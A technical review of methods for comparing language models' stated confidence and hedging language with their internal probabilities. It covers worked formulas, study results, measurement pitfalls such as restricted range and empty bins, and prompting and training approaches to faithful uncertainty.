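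Kim and Kang showed models answers without saying who had written them, and found a smaller preference for a model's own answers. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The form of a correct answer had a larger effect, with models giving the standard form of a name 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form.

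Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which reduced the average calibration error for percentages from 0.61 to 0.43. This helps developers who want better predictions of accuracy. Investigators who want to know whether a model reports its own confidence honestly should still ask about "your answer", as users do, and can also present the answer as the user's for comparison.

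### One figure or an average

A model that writes "95" may have been nearly as likely to write "60". With access to token probabilities, an investigator can take the probability q(i) of each figure i from 0 to 100, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute

average stated confidence = Σ q(i) × i / 100.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.2 to "60", its average confidence across these replies is 0.865. If it assigns 0.9 to "95" and 0.1 to "90", the average is 0.945. The most likely reply is "95" in both cases, so only the average shows the difference. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the same set of probabilities and uses it to train models to state better confidence figures.

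Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so the probability of "95" is the probability of "9" multiplied by the probability of "5" after it. Without token probabilities, an investigator can estimate the average stated confidence by averaging repeated replies. The average helps show what information the model's scores contain, but a user sees only one figure, so a test of what the model tells users needs that figure too.

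### Faults in the replies

The most common fault is that the figures cluster near the top of the scale. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes a more extreme case, in which Gemma 4 gave a figure of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a set of hard exam questions. These figures were useless for analysis, but Gemma 4's replies to the same questions on the ten named levels still varied, so the clustering was at least partly due to the format. A correlation near zero between such figures and an internal measure does not show that the two disagree, because the measurement has failed. Instructions may not help. When Zhang and colleagues told models to make their figures reflect their softmax probabilities, neither the average figure nor the figures' correlation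 with those probabilities changed significantly. But cues in the tone of the request can raise the figure.

Models often state round numbers when asked how confident they are. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. Answers with the same stated confidence may therefore have quite different internal probabilities.

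Some replies contain no usable number. In a pilot test where Dai and Wang did not ask for a whole number, about 8% of replies had decimals or ranges such as "85–90". Kim and Kang lost about 10% of replies in their worst case, mostly because long answers reached the length limit before the model had written its probability. This removes questions that produce long answers, so the losses are not random. Replies that a program can read may still be uninformative. One base model in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gave readable replies at least 99% of the time but used essentially two of the five confidence levels.

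Asking a model to state its confidence can also affect its answer. Zhang and colleagues ran eight tasks with and without this request and found no change in accuracy and only modest changes in the probabilities of base models. The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answer fixed and either rephrased the confidence question or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. For 4% to 9% of answers, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the request and found that stated confidence was less stable when the confidence question changed than when the original question did.

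### A sample prompt and its checks

After the model has answered a question, the investigator can send this message in the same conversation:

> How likely is it that your answer is correct? Reply with a single whole number from 0 to 20 and nothing else. Use 0 if it is certainly wrong, 10 if it is as likely to be right as wrong, and 20 if it is certainly right.

A reply of 19 becomes a confidence of 0.95. The message explains the middle of the scale because "no confidence" could mean that the answer is certainly wrong or that the model has no idea. The model is asked for its confidence after it answers, so the request cannot change the answer. The investigator can first try the prompt on a few hundred questions that are not in the main test.

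| Check | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | Count replies that are not whole numbers from 0 to 20 | More than a few per cent, or mostly on one kind of question |
| Spread | Count the different figures and the share of the commonest | One figure makes up most replies |
| Round numbers | Find the share of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | Far above 24%, their share of the scale |
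| Rewording | Ask for the chance that the answer is wrong and subtract it from 20 | Figures often move by 2 or more |
| Rival answers | Present Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in turn as the model's answer | The three figures add up to well over 20 |
| Absurd answer | Present "Queen Victoria" as the model's answer | The figure stays high |

The percentages and cut-offs here are rules of thumb. A high share of round numbers is a warning sign only if the model also uses few other numbers, since many answers may deserve a 20. If most replies are 19 or 20, the ten named levels with their ranges are a sensible format to try next. The investigator should choose a format before comparing any figures with the internal measure.

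## Comparing stated and internal numbers question by question

For a given internal measure and way of asking the model for its confidence, each question yields two numbers, such as an option probability of 0.60 for "Canberra" and a stated confidence of 95%. These numbers can agree in two senses. One is association, meaning that the stated number rises and falls with the internal one across questions. The other is distance, meaning how close the two numbers are. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

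### Association and distance

For a set of questions with internal confidence x and stated confidence y, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the numbers. Distance is the average of |x − y|. Suppose that two models have the same option probabilities on five questions, but Model A always states a figure close to 100% and Model B always states 75%.

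| Question | Internal (option probability) | Model A states | Model B states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | none |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | none |
| Mean distance | | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Model A ranks its answers in exactly the right order, but its stated confidence would lead a reader to think the last one is nearly certain, when the model's internal probability for it was about 50%. Model B's stated numbers are closer to its internal ones on average, but they don't show which answers are shaky. Its correlation is undefined because the denominator is zero. Researchers must either count such cases as 0 or leave them out, and leaving them out inflates the average by removing the least informative models.

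Calibration needs its own line in the results because the pairs of internal and stated probabilities don't show which answers are correct. If each row represents a hundred questions and the answers are right exactly as often as the option probabilities imply, from 95 times down to 50, overall accuracy is 73%. The expected calibration error is then 0.24 for Model A's stated figures and 0.02 for Model B's. If the answers are instead right 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95 times, Model A's stated figures are perfectly calibrated and Model B's error is 0.22. The correlations and distances in the table are the same in both cases.

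### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They gave six models five sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense, riddles and school science, and calculated the Spearman correlation between option probability and stated confidence on a six-level scale. The averages below are based on their coefficients for the five sets; they themselves report an average of 0.42 for GPT-4.

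| Model | Lowest of five sets | Highest of five sets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3, oldest version | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The researchers tentatively link the rise along the OpenAI series to RLHF, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The near-zero values for the two small open models are partly due to failed measurement. Phi-2 sometimes replied with several confidence levels, and Zephyr sometimes explained the answer or repeated the options without choosing a level.

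Kumar and colleagues mark every coefficient as significant at p < 0.01, including one of 0.00 for Phi-2 on riddles. That can't be right, because a correlation that rounds to 0.00 is smaller than 0.005 and would need more than 250,000 questions to reach that level. Significance matters little here anyway, because with several thousand questions even a correlation of 0.04 passes the test, and that is far too weak to be useful.

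The rating prompt was also unusual. It presented the question as one that "a language model" had been asked, showed the options and the chosen answer, and requested a rating of certainty in "the model's answer". This was meant to reduce any bias towards the model's own work, but it meant that the model rated an anonymous answer. As the previous section described, attributing an answer to the model raises its stated confidence. The association between stated confidence and internal probability seems less sensitive to attribution. For the RLHF version of GPT-3, the average correlation over the five sets was 0.31 with the anonymous wording and 0.32 with "your answer", when both prompts showed the options. Five versions of the prompt gave averages between 0.28 and 0.32, so the preference for the anonymous version was based on its having the highest correlation in two of the five sets.

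The researchers also sorted answers into four types, according to whether each figure was high or low. These are GPT-4's answers to school-science questions:

| Question and answer | Option probability | Stated confidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are buses used for? Transporting humans | 1.00 | 1.00 | Consistent alignment |
| What do wolves use to warn other wolves? Discreet shouting | 0.98 | 0.00 | Internal overconfidence |
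| Who can prevent injury by forming protective plates over the ends of the fingers? Keratin | 0.64 | 1.00 | External overconfidence |
| Cucumbers and what have a mutualism in which both species benefit? Trees | 0.60 | 0.00 | Consistent discordance |

The names of the types can mislead. "Overconfidence" implies that one of the figures is too high, which nobody can tell without the correct answer. The answer "discreet shouting" may be the best of a poor list, so both figures for the wolves could be reasonable. The scheme also describes only a rough association and ignores the distance between the figures. The last type counts as consistent because both figures are on the low side, but they are 0.60 apart. The figures for keratin, which count as a mismatch, are only 0.36 apart.

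### How averaging inflates the correlation

Averaging across answers before calculating the correlation can make it much higher. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, calculated it both ways. They gave four models short factual questions and told them to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. The internal measure was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. All four models answered questions taken from Google searches, and the two OpenAI models also answered questions about celebrities' parents and those parents' children.

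Across individual answers, the Spearman correlation between internal and stated confidence ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. The researchers then sorted the answers by internal confidence, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated the groups' average internal and stated confidence. Six of the eight coefficients rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Instruct on the parent questions, at 0.12, and ChatGPT on the child questions, at 0.48.

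Averaging cancels the scatter of individual answers and leaves the trend. If the correlation over single answers is r and each group holds m of them, the correlation between group averages is roughly

r / √( r² + (1 − r²) / m ).

If the correlation across individual answers is 0.20, putting 100 answers in each group gives a grouped correlation of 0.90. A high grouped correlation is good evidence that some link exists, but a user reads one answer at a time, and the correlation for single answers is still 0.20.

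The two-word format has the opposite effect, because it limits how high the single-answer correlation can go. If a share p of the replies are "uncertain", the Spearman correlation with a finely graded internal measure can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)), even when the model writes "uncertain" after exactly the answers that score lowest on that measure. Llama 2 wrote "uncertain" after 19% of its answers to the search questions, so its ceiling was about 0.68, and the observed 0.24 is about a third of that. Correlations from formats with few levels therefore somewhat understate the underlying link, and investigators shouldn't compare them directly with those from a scale of 0 to 100.

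### Thirty open models

Zhang and colleagues applied all three measures on a larger scale in August 2026. They tested 30 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase, temporal reasoning and general knowledge. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply, and the internal measure was the option probability. Two further tasks required free-form answers.

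The researchers first averaged internal probability and stated confidence within each combination of task, model and prompt. The Pearson correlation across these averages was 0.48. The mean correlation between individual questions' internal and stated values within a combination was only 0.135. Each of the large tasks contributed 200 questions, so a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, and a value of 0.135 in any one combination would be hard to tell from zero.

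The 0.48 correlation comes mostly from mixing two kinds of model, unlike the grouped figures from Ni's team. Instruction-tuned models had higher option probabilities and higher stated confidence than base models, and pooling two groups when one is higher on both measures produces a correlation even if neither group has one. Measured separately, the correlation between averages was 0.26 for base models and about zero for instruction-tuned models.

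| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages of settings | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Mean correlation, question by question | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Mean distance | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The first two rows do not contradict each other, because the first compares tasks and the second compares questions within a task. Tuned models did not state higher confidence on tasks where their option probabilities were higher. Within a task, they did slightly better than base models at stating higher confidence on questions where their option probabilities were higher, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Their distance and calibration error were significantly worse than those of base models. A study could therefore conclude that tuning helps if it reported only correlation, or that it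 hurts if it reported only calibration.

Some of the finer patterns are weaker than Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests. They report closer association on easier tasks, but this trend was statistically reliable only after they removed one of the eight tasks, which involved humorous misspellings of names and had low accuracy but high association. On that task, stated confidence may have followed how familiar a name looked, and familiarity would also raise the option probability without making the answer right. The differences between model families were clearer, with mean correlations of 0.08 for Llama, 0.14 for Mistral and 0.18 for Qwen.

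On the free-answer tasks, the researchers compared stated confidence with negative semantic entropy over five sampled answers. On trivia questions, the correlation in ten tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and was usually higher than in the matching base model. On questions about a passage, most correlations were near zero. The prompts may partly explain the low correlations, because their example questions and answers included confidence figures that the researchers had chosen at random. This could teach a model that the number is unrelated to the answer.

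The result can depend heavily on which internal measure is used. For one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the classification tasks, stated confidence correlated positively with option probability in 15 of 16 comparisons, but negatively with sign-reversed entropy over the same options in 11 of 16. The two results are not strictly comparable, because for the entropy test the researchers averaged the model's ratings of every option instead of using its rating of the chosen one.

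The same paper tests the effect of tone on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers inserted praise ("You are a genius"), criticism, or an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, before the question. Average stated confidence was 8.43 out of 10 without any remark, 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after irrelevant remarks. Its correlation with option probability fell from 0.27 without a remark to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.18 respectively. Irrelevant remarks raised confidence slightly more than criticism did, so only praise seems to have an effect beyond that of adding any text. Although the rises in confidence were small, praise cut the correlation by about half.

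A weak association can still be somewhat useful. In a small experiment with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when each answer counted equally, 75.3% when answers were weighted by three named confidence levels, and 78.3% when they were weighted by a confidence score from 0 to 10.

### Crowding near the top

Correlation depends on how much the two numbers vary as well as on how closely they are linked. If an investigator looks only at a narrow slice of one of them, the same scatter hides more of the trend. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When the spread of the internal measure shrinks to a fraction u of its former size and everything else stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

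r × u / √( 1 − r² + r² u² ).

With r = 0.50 and u = 0.25, the result is 0.14. The model still turns internal confidence into a stated figure in the same way.

This fits much of what Zhang and colleagues observed. The average option probability was 0.88 in the tuned models and about 0.6 in the base models, and it was even closer to 1 in larger tuned models. With so little variation left in the probabilities, association stayed flat or fell as tuned models grew. In base models, the stated scores were clustered instead. Smaller base models mostly wrote 8 or 10 whatever the question, while larger ones used more of the scale, and association rose with size. Changes between versions fit the same pattern. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

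The researchers fitted a statistical model to 363 combinations of task, model and prompt. Combinations with a wider spread of stated scores had higher correlation, but also greater distance and a larger mismatch between the levels of the two figures. Model B in the worked example shows the same trade-off, since it keeps a small distance by never varying. The model's family, version and type usually mattered less once the researchers accounted for the averages and spreads of the two figures. They describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because many different internal values produce the same stated number. Their analysis is correlational, so it does not show that forcing a model to spread out its figures would improve them.

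When scores are bunched together, a low correlation can mean that the questions were too alike, in which case harder questions should reveal the link, or that stated confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. Researchers can distinguish the two by varying the difficulty and checking whether stated confidence changes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) did this by degrading food photographs with blur, glare, compression, darkness and other faults, then having two small models identify each dish from four options. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, was correct on 99% of the clean pictures and 22% of the darkest ones, but its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its average token probability fell by only 0.06 in the darkest pictures.

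This experiment also shows how crowding can hide a difference between token probability and stated confidence. On clean pictures, both had a low calibration error because both were high and the model was nearly always right. But the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.92 for token probability and 0.49, about chance, for stated confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures cut the calibration error of stated confidence there from 0.090 to 0.002, by moving a nearly constant 0.90 to a nearly constant 0.99. The same setting raised the error on the darkest pictures from 0.65 to 0.76.

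The evidence that token probability does better than stated confidence is thin. Ferdous used about 100 pictures per condition, so 99% accuracy means a single mistake, and the score of 0.92 means only that most of the right answers had a higher token probability than that one wrong answer. In the darkest pictures, where the model made many mistakes, token probability scored 0.62 and stated confidence 0.68. The evidence that stated confidence stayed stuck at one figure is stronger, though he tried only one wording of the request on the model in the main test.

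### How the conditions of measurement change the result

Even when the calculation is sound, the result can depend on where the investigator reads the internal probability. As described earlier, Kim and Kang found that the prompt before an answer changes both its token probability and its rank among the other answers. Stated confidence, which they kept fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702. This was on average 0.134 higher than the AUROC of token confidence read after a bare question, but 0.055 lower than that of token confidence read in the prompt that had produced the answer. They compared each measure with correctness, not with the other, but a change in ranking could also change the rank correlation between the two.

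The effect also appeared in all four larger models tested, up to 72 billion parameters, and was weaker in base models. With multiple-choice questions, where both prompts asked for a single letter, it was small in four models out of five. Correlations based on option probabilities, like those of Kumar and colleagues, are therefore probably less affected by it than correlations for free-form answers.

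In an audit of twelve comparisons, Kim and Kang found that Kumar and colleagues had read the internal probability in a prompt that did not ask about confidence, while Ni and colleagues had read it in one that did. The difference between GPT-4's 0.42 and ChatGPT's 0.20 to 0.28 over single answers may be partly due to the models, but the studies also used different prompts, internal measures, rating scales and types of question.

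Another easy mistake is to compare the internal probability of one answer with the stated confidence in another. When Kim and Kang scored the benchmark's reference answer instead of the model's own, average token confidence with the original prompt fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The stated confidence still referred to the model's own answer, so comparing the two was meaningless.

For every question, an investigator can save the exact prompt, the model's answer and both figures, then plot the two distributions before calculating anything. If the stated figures cluster near the top of the scale, the investigator first tries another format, as in the earlier checks, or a wider range of questions. Otherwise the investigator calculates the correlation and distance between the two figures separately for each model and task, then averages the results, and reports each figure's calibration error alongside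 them. Kim and Kang also recommend paired intervals, calculated by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's figures together, and repeating the calculation thousands of times. In their own comparison, they call one figure better only if the interval for the difference excludes zero.

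## Checking whether hedging words match the model's uncertainty

Users rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a number, so the only signs of doubt they usually see are hedges such as "I think" or "probably". To compare a hedge with internal confidence, researchers have to convert the wording of each claim into a number between 0 and 1. Most use a method that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024.

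### Scoring the wording

The investigator first splits the answer into claims. "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament probably moved there in 1927" contains two, and the hedge applies only to the second. Each claim then gets a decisiveness score, the probability a reader would give it based only on the answer's wording. Some earlier work recorded only whether a claim had a hedge, which puts "almost certainly" in the same class as "at a guess".

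A second language model, the judge, assigns the scores after reading a few example sentences that are already scored. Yona and colleagues (2024) tested their judge, Gemini Ultra, by adding hedges to 100 answers and comparing its scores with a survey in which people had given probabilities to the same phrases. They reported general agreement but gave no coefficient. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 300 answers. Scores from the 2024 method had a Pearson correlation of 0.21 with people's average ratings, while scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash with a new prompt had a correlation of 0.67.

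Even the better judge accounts for less than half of the variation in people's ratings. Newer judges seem to do better on short texts. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report a correlation of 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge's score may also depend on whether the claim is true, since the judge has probably learned facts such as Canberra being the capital of Australia. An investigator can check for this by putting the same hedge in front of true and false claims and comparing the scores.

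### Scoring an answer

For internal confidence, Yona and colleagues use sampling agreement over 20 extra answers. The faithfulness of an answer with n claims is then

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|,

where the sum runs over every claim A. Suppose 19 of the 20 samples are compatible with Canberra being the capital, but only 7 are compatible with the move in 1927. The confidences are 0.95 and 0.35. If the judge gives the two claims decisiveness scores of 1.0 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.25. Their average is 0.15, so faithfulness is 0.85. Without the word "probably", the second gap would be 0.65 and faithfulness would fall to 0.65.

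The formula penalises needless hedges as much as missing ones, and the score doesn't show which error the model made. Averaging over claims can also hide a serious mismatch. An answer with nine claims whose wording matches the model's confidence exactly, and one unhedged claim in which the model has a confidence of only 0.2, still scores 0.92.

Long answers raise another problem, because many samples won't mention a given claim. Yona and colleagues, who worked with short answers, count those samples as agreeing with it. Liu and colleagues check whether each sample supports the claim. If 5 of 20 samples give the date as 1927 and the rest leave it out, the first method gives a confidence of 1.0 and a strict application of the second gives 0.25, so the same "probably" could count as underconfident under the first and overconfident under the second.

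### Averaging evenly over confidence levels

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers rewards models for being certain. A model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 without conveying any uncertainty. To avoid this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

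A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness at confidence c is 1 − (1 − c) = c. Averaged evenly over all confidence levels, that is

∫ c dc from 0 to 1 = 1/2.

The ten bins give the same result because their averages are about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Yona and colleagues therefore use 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence.

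That baseline is too low for a model that hedges everything. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, the same calculation gives

cMFG = 0.5 + d(1 − d).

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no hedges) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that calls every answer "possible" can score 0.75 on cMFG, although its wording carries no information about which answers are doubtful. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for random decisiveness, which is correct if the model chooses at random between the two extremes, but levels drawn evenly from the whole range score about 0.67. An investigator can find the right baseline by shuffling the decisiveness scores among the answers and recalculating cMFG. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled score is evidence that the hedges follow confidence.

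### What models do without training

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on questions from Google searches and on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure people and works. When the prompt asked only for a one-sentence answer, cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. The models wrote no hedges, although their confidence was often well below 1. On PopQA, the most confident model averaged 0.8.

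The researchers then added an instruction to hedge when uncertain and only then. This produced the best result in the study, 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model scored 0.59 on the search questions. With four worked examples added to the instruction, its PopQA score fell to 0.53. GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 0.63. Plots of two of the best combinations showed only a weak link between decisiveness and confidence, as the models sometimes hedged confident answers and stated doubtful ones flatly. The best score is below what a model could get by hedging every answer equally. The weak judge is a bigger problem for these prompted results than for the unprompted ones, since almost any judge would rate the decisiveness of an unhedged answer close to 1.

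Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. When the prompt did not ask for hedging, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best tested prompt for each model and dataset raised the range to between 0.50 and 0.62, but no single prompt was consistently best. Across datasets, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was statistically reliable in only two of the 16 models, a Llama base model (0.65) and an early training stage of the Tulu 3 model (0.40).

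A model that never hedges should score 0.5 if every bin contains answers, so scores far below 0.5 need an explanation. GPT-4o mini scored 0.00 on a test of spotting false statements, which would require a full-point gap between its wording and its confidence on nearly every answer. Empty bins may be the cause. If a model never hedges and its confidence is always between 0.9 and 1, it scores about 0.95 when the program skips empty bins and about 0.10 when it counts them as zero. Gani and colleagues point out that when confidence falls in a narrow range, the measure becomes unstable or depends on how researchers treat empty bins.

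The same doubt applies to the finding that methods for improving accuracy-based calibration can harm faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried three such methods on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling raised cMFG in eight of the 16 cases and lowered it in five. The other two, a prompt that makes the model list facts and reflect on them and a method that gives more weight to relevant tokens, cut scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The drop is large, but the low scores could reflect the bins as well as the wording.

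Gani and colleagues use a revised measure, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence a model uses. It forms bins with equal numbers of answers and weights each bin by its width. This avoids empty bins, but the measure no longer has a fixed baseline. For example, a model whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1.0 scores about 0.8 if it never hedges. A cMFG* score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's confidence range or a shuffled baseline.

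### Hedges in a chain of reasoning

Sampling agreement is harder to measure for models that write a long derivation, because two derivations may not contain the same steps. Gani and colleagues keep the text before a given step, sample ten continuations, and have a judge model count how many are consistent with the original step. They do this for up to 20 steps per derivation and score the decisiveness of each step as a whole.

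They compared the result with two other internal measures, one combining token probabilities with hidden states and one using token probabilities alone. The three often disagreed about the same text. On a set of very hard expert questions, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly, and its average confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the measure. The average decisiveness of its steps was 0.55, so its hedging would look too cautious by 27 points on one measure and by 6 on another. The measure that uses only token probabilities also isn't a probability. It averages the negative logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1, so the choice of 8 partly determines the gap.

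Gani and colleagues also compared models trained to reason with versions of the same models without that training. Reasoning training by itself did not make the wording match the models' uncertainty more closely, and prompts that had helped other models mostly did not help reasoning models.

### Do models have their own meanings for hedges?

All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people, writing "perhaps" whenever about 90% of its samples agree. An ordinary reader would misjudge its confidence, but an investigator could build a table that maps the model's "perhaps" to 0.9.

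In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the marker internal confidence, which is the average sampling agreement of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, dropped phrases that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated having no hedge as a marker of its own.

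They then used the values from one set of questions to predict the confidence behind the same phrases in other questions. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a table built on one task to convert phrases into confidence values would often be wrong by about a quarter of the scale on another.

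The order of the phrases looked more stable. The researchers ranked each model's phrases by confidence in every dataset and correlated the rankings. The correlation was at least 0.68 in most models, but for most models much of that correlation came from the sentences without hedges.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
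|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models fairly reliably hedge when they are less confident and not when they are more confident, but their choice between "likely" and "possibly" has no stable meaning. The smallest Qwen model in the table is an exception. A reader could still learn something from whether a model hedges, though less than the variety of phrases suggests.

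A low error across tasks can also be misleading, because predictions are easy when nearly every phrase has the same value. In Qwen3 32B, the error rises only from 0.11 to 0.13, but the standard deviation of its phrases' values is about 17% of their average. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 8%. Liu and Cohan found that larger models generally had more stable values but separated their phrases less. They ruled out a lack of variation in the underlying confidence as the cause, since that confidence usually covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

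The shifts between tasks also followed difficulty. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset averaged 0.6 or more. This would happen if models chose phrases largely out of habit, because the average confidence behind any phrase would then be higher on easy tasks and lower on hard ones. The evidence counts against a consistent private vocabulary, at least for short answers with one hedge per sentence.

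### Prompts about self-knowledge

MetaFaith is also the name of a prompting method proposed by Liu and colleagues. They give a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a master prompt and have it write an instruction for the model they want to improve. The instruction goes at the start of every conversation, so the method needs no training or access to the model's internals. One version asks the model to reflect in writing on its certainty before answering. Another tells the model that it is very good at recognising when it is right or wrong. The most successful version adds examples of hedging language to that description.

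The researchers generated 20 prompts of each version to check that the result didn't depend on lucky wording. On PopQA, a simple request to hedge gave GPT-4o mini a score of 0.57 and Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 0.60. The best version raised these to 0.75 and about 0.73. When the researchers removed the description of self-knowledge and kept the hedging examples, the two models reached about 0.69 and 0.67, so the examples produced more than half of the gain in both models. Across all datasets, the largest average gain over the simple request was 0.24. Human raters preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons.

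Telling a model that it knows its own limits gives it no new information about them, and some of the gain may come from more hedging in general. A model that words every answer alike can get a cMFG of at most 0.75. Liu and Cohan found some support for the general-hedging explanation when they tried a similar prompt on four models. The differences in confidence between phrases shrank in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B the standard deviation fell from 29% of the average to 13%. The raters' preference doesn't show whether the hedging matches the model's uncertainty, because a person reading an answer can't see how often the model's samples agree.

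### Training on the model's own samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to their own sampling agreement. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, needs no correct answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
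3. Look up that share in a table of nine hedges, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. Add the hedge to the answer, either by having another model work it into the sentence or by attaching a short sentence such as "It is possible."
5. Train the model on the hedged answers.

If six of ten sampled answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, each Canberra answer matches five of the other nine and gets "likely" (0.56). Each Sydney answer gets "unlikely" (0.22) and the Melbourne answer gets "impossible" (0). The training set keeps all ten answers, so training should teach the wording without changing how often the model gives each answer.

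The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 PopQA questions. When the hedge was worked into the sentence, cMFG rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for a prompt asking for hedges. The 13-billion-parameter model kept its gain on two other sets of factual questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. A different list of nine hedges gave a slightly higher score, so the result doesn't depend on the particular words.

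These scores are only a little above what uniform hedging can achieve, but the trained models used a range of phrases. The wording can be strange. On PopQA, the 13-billion-parameter model called its answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" 54% of the time. One reply to a question about who directed the film Two of Us was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". Low agreement among the sampled answers justifies the low probability, but the sentence reads as a denial. A person would probably say "I don't know" or "my best guess is".

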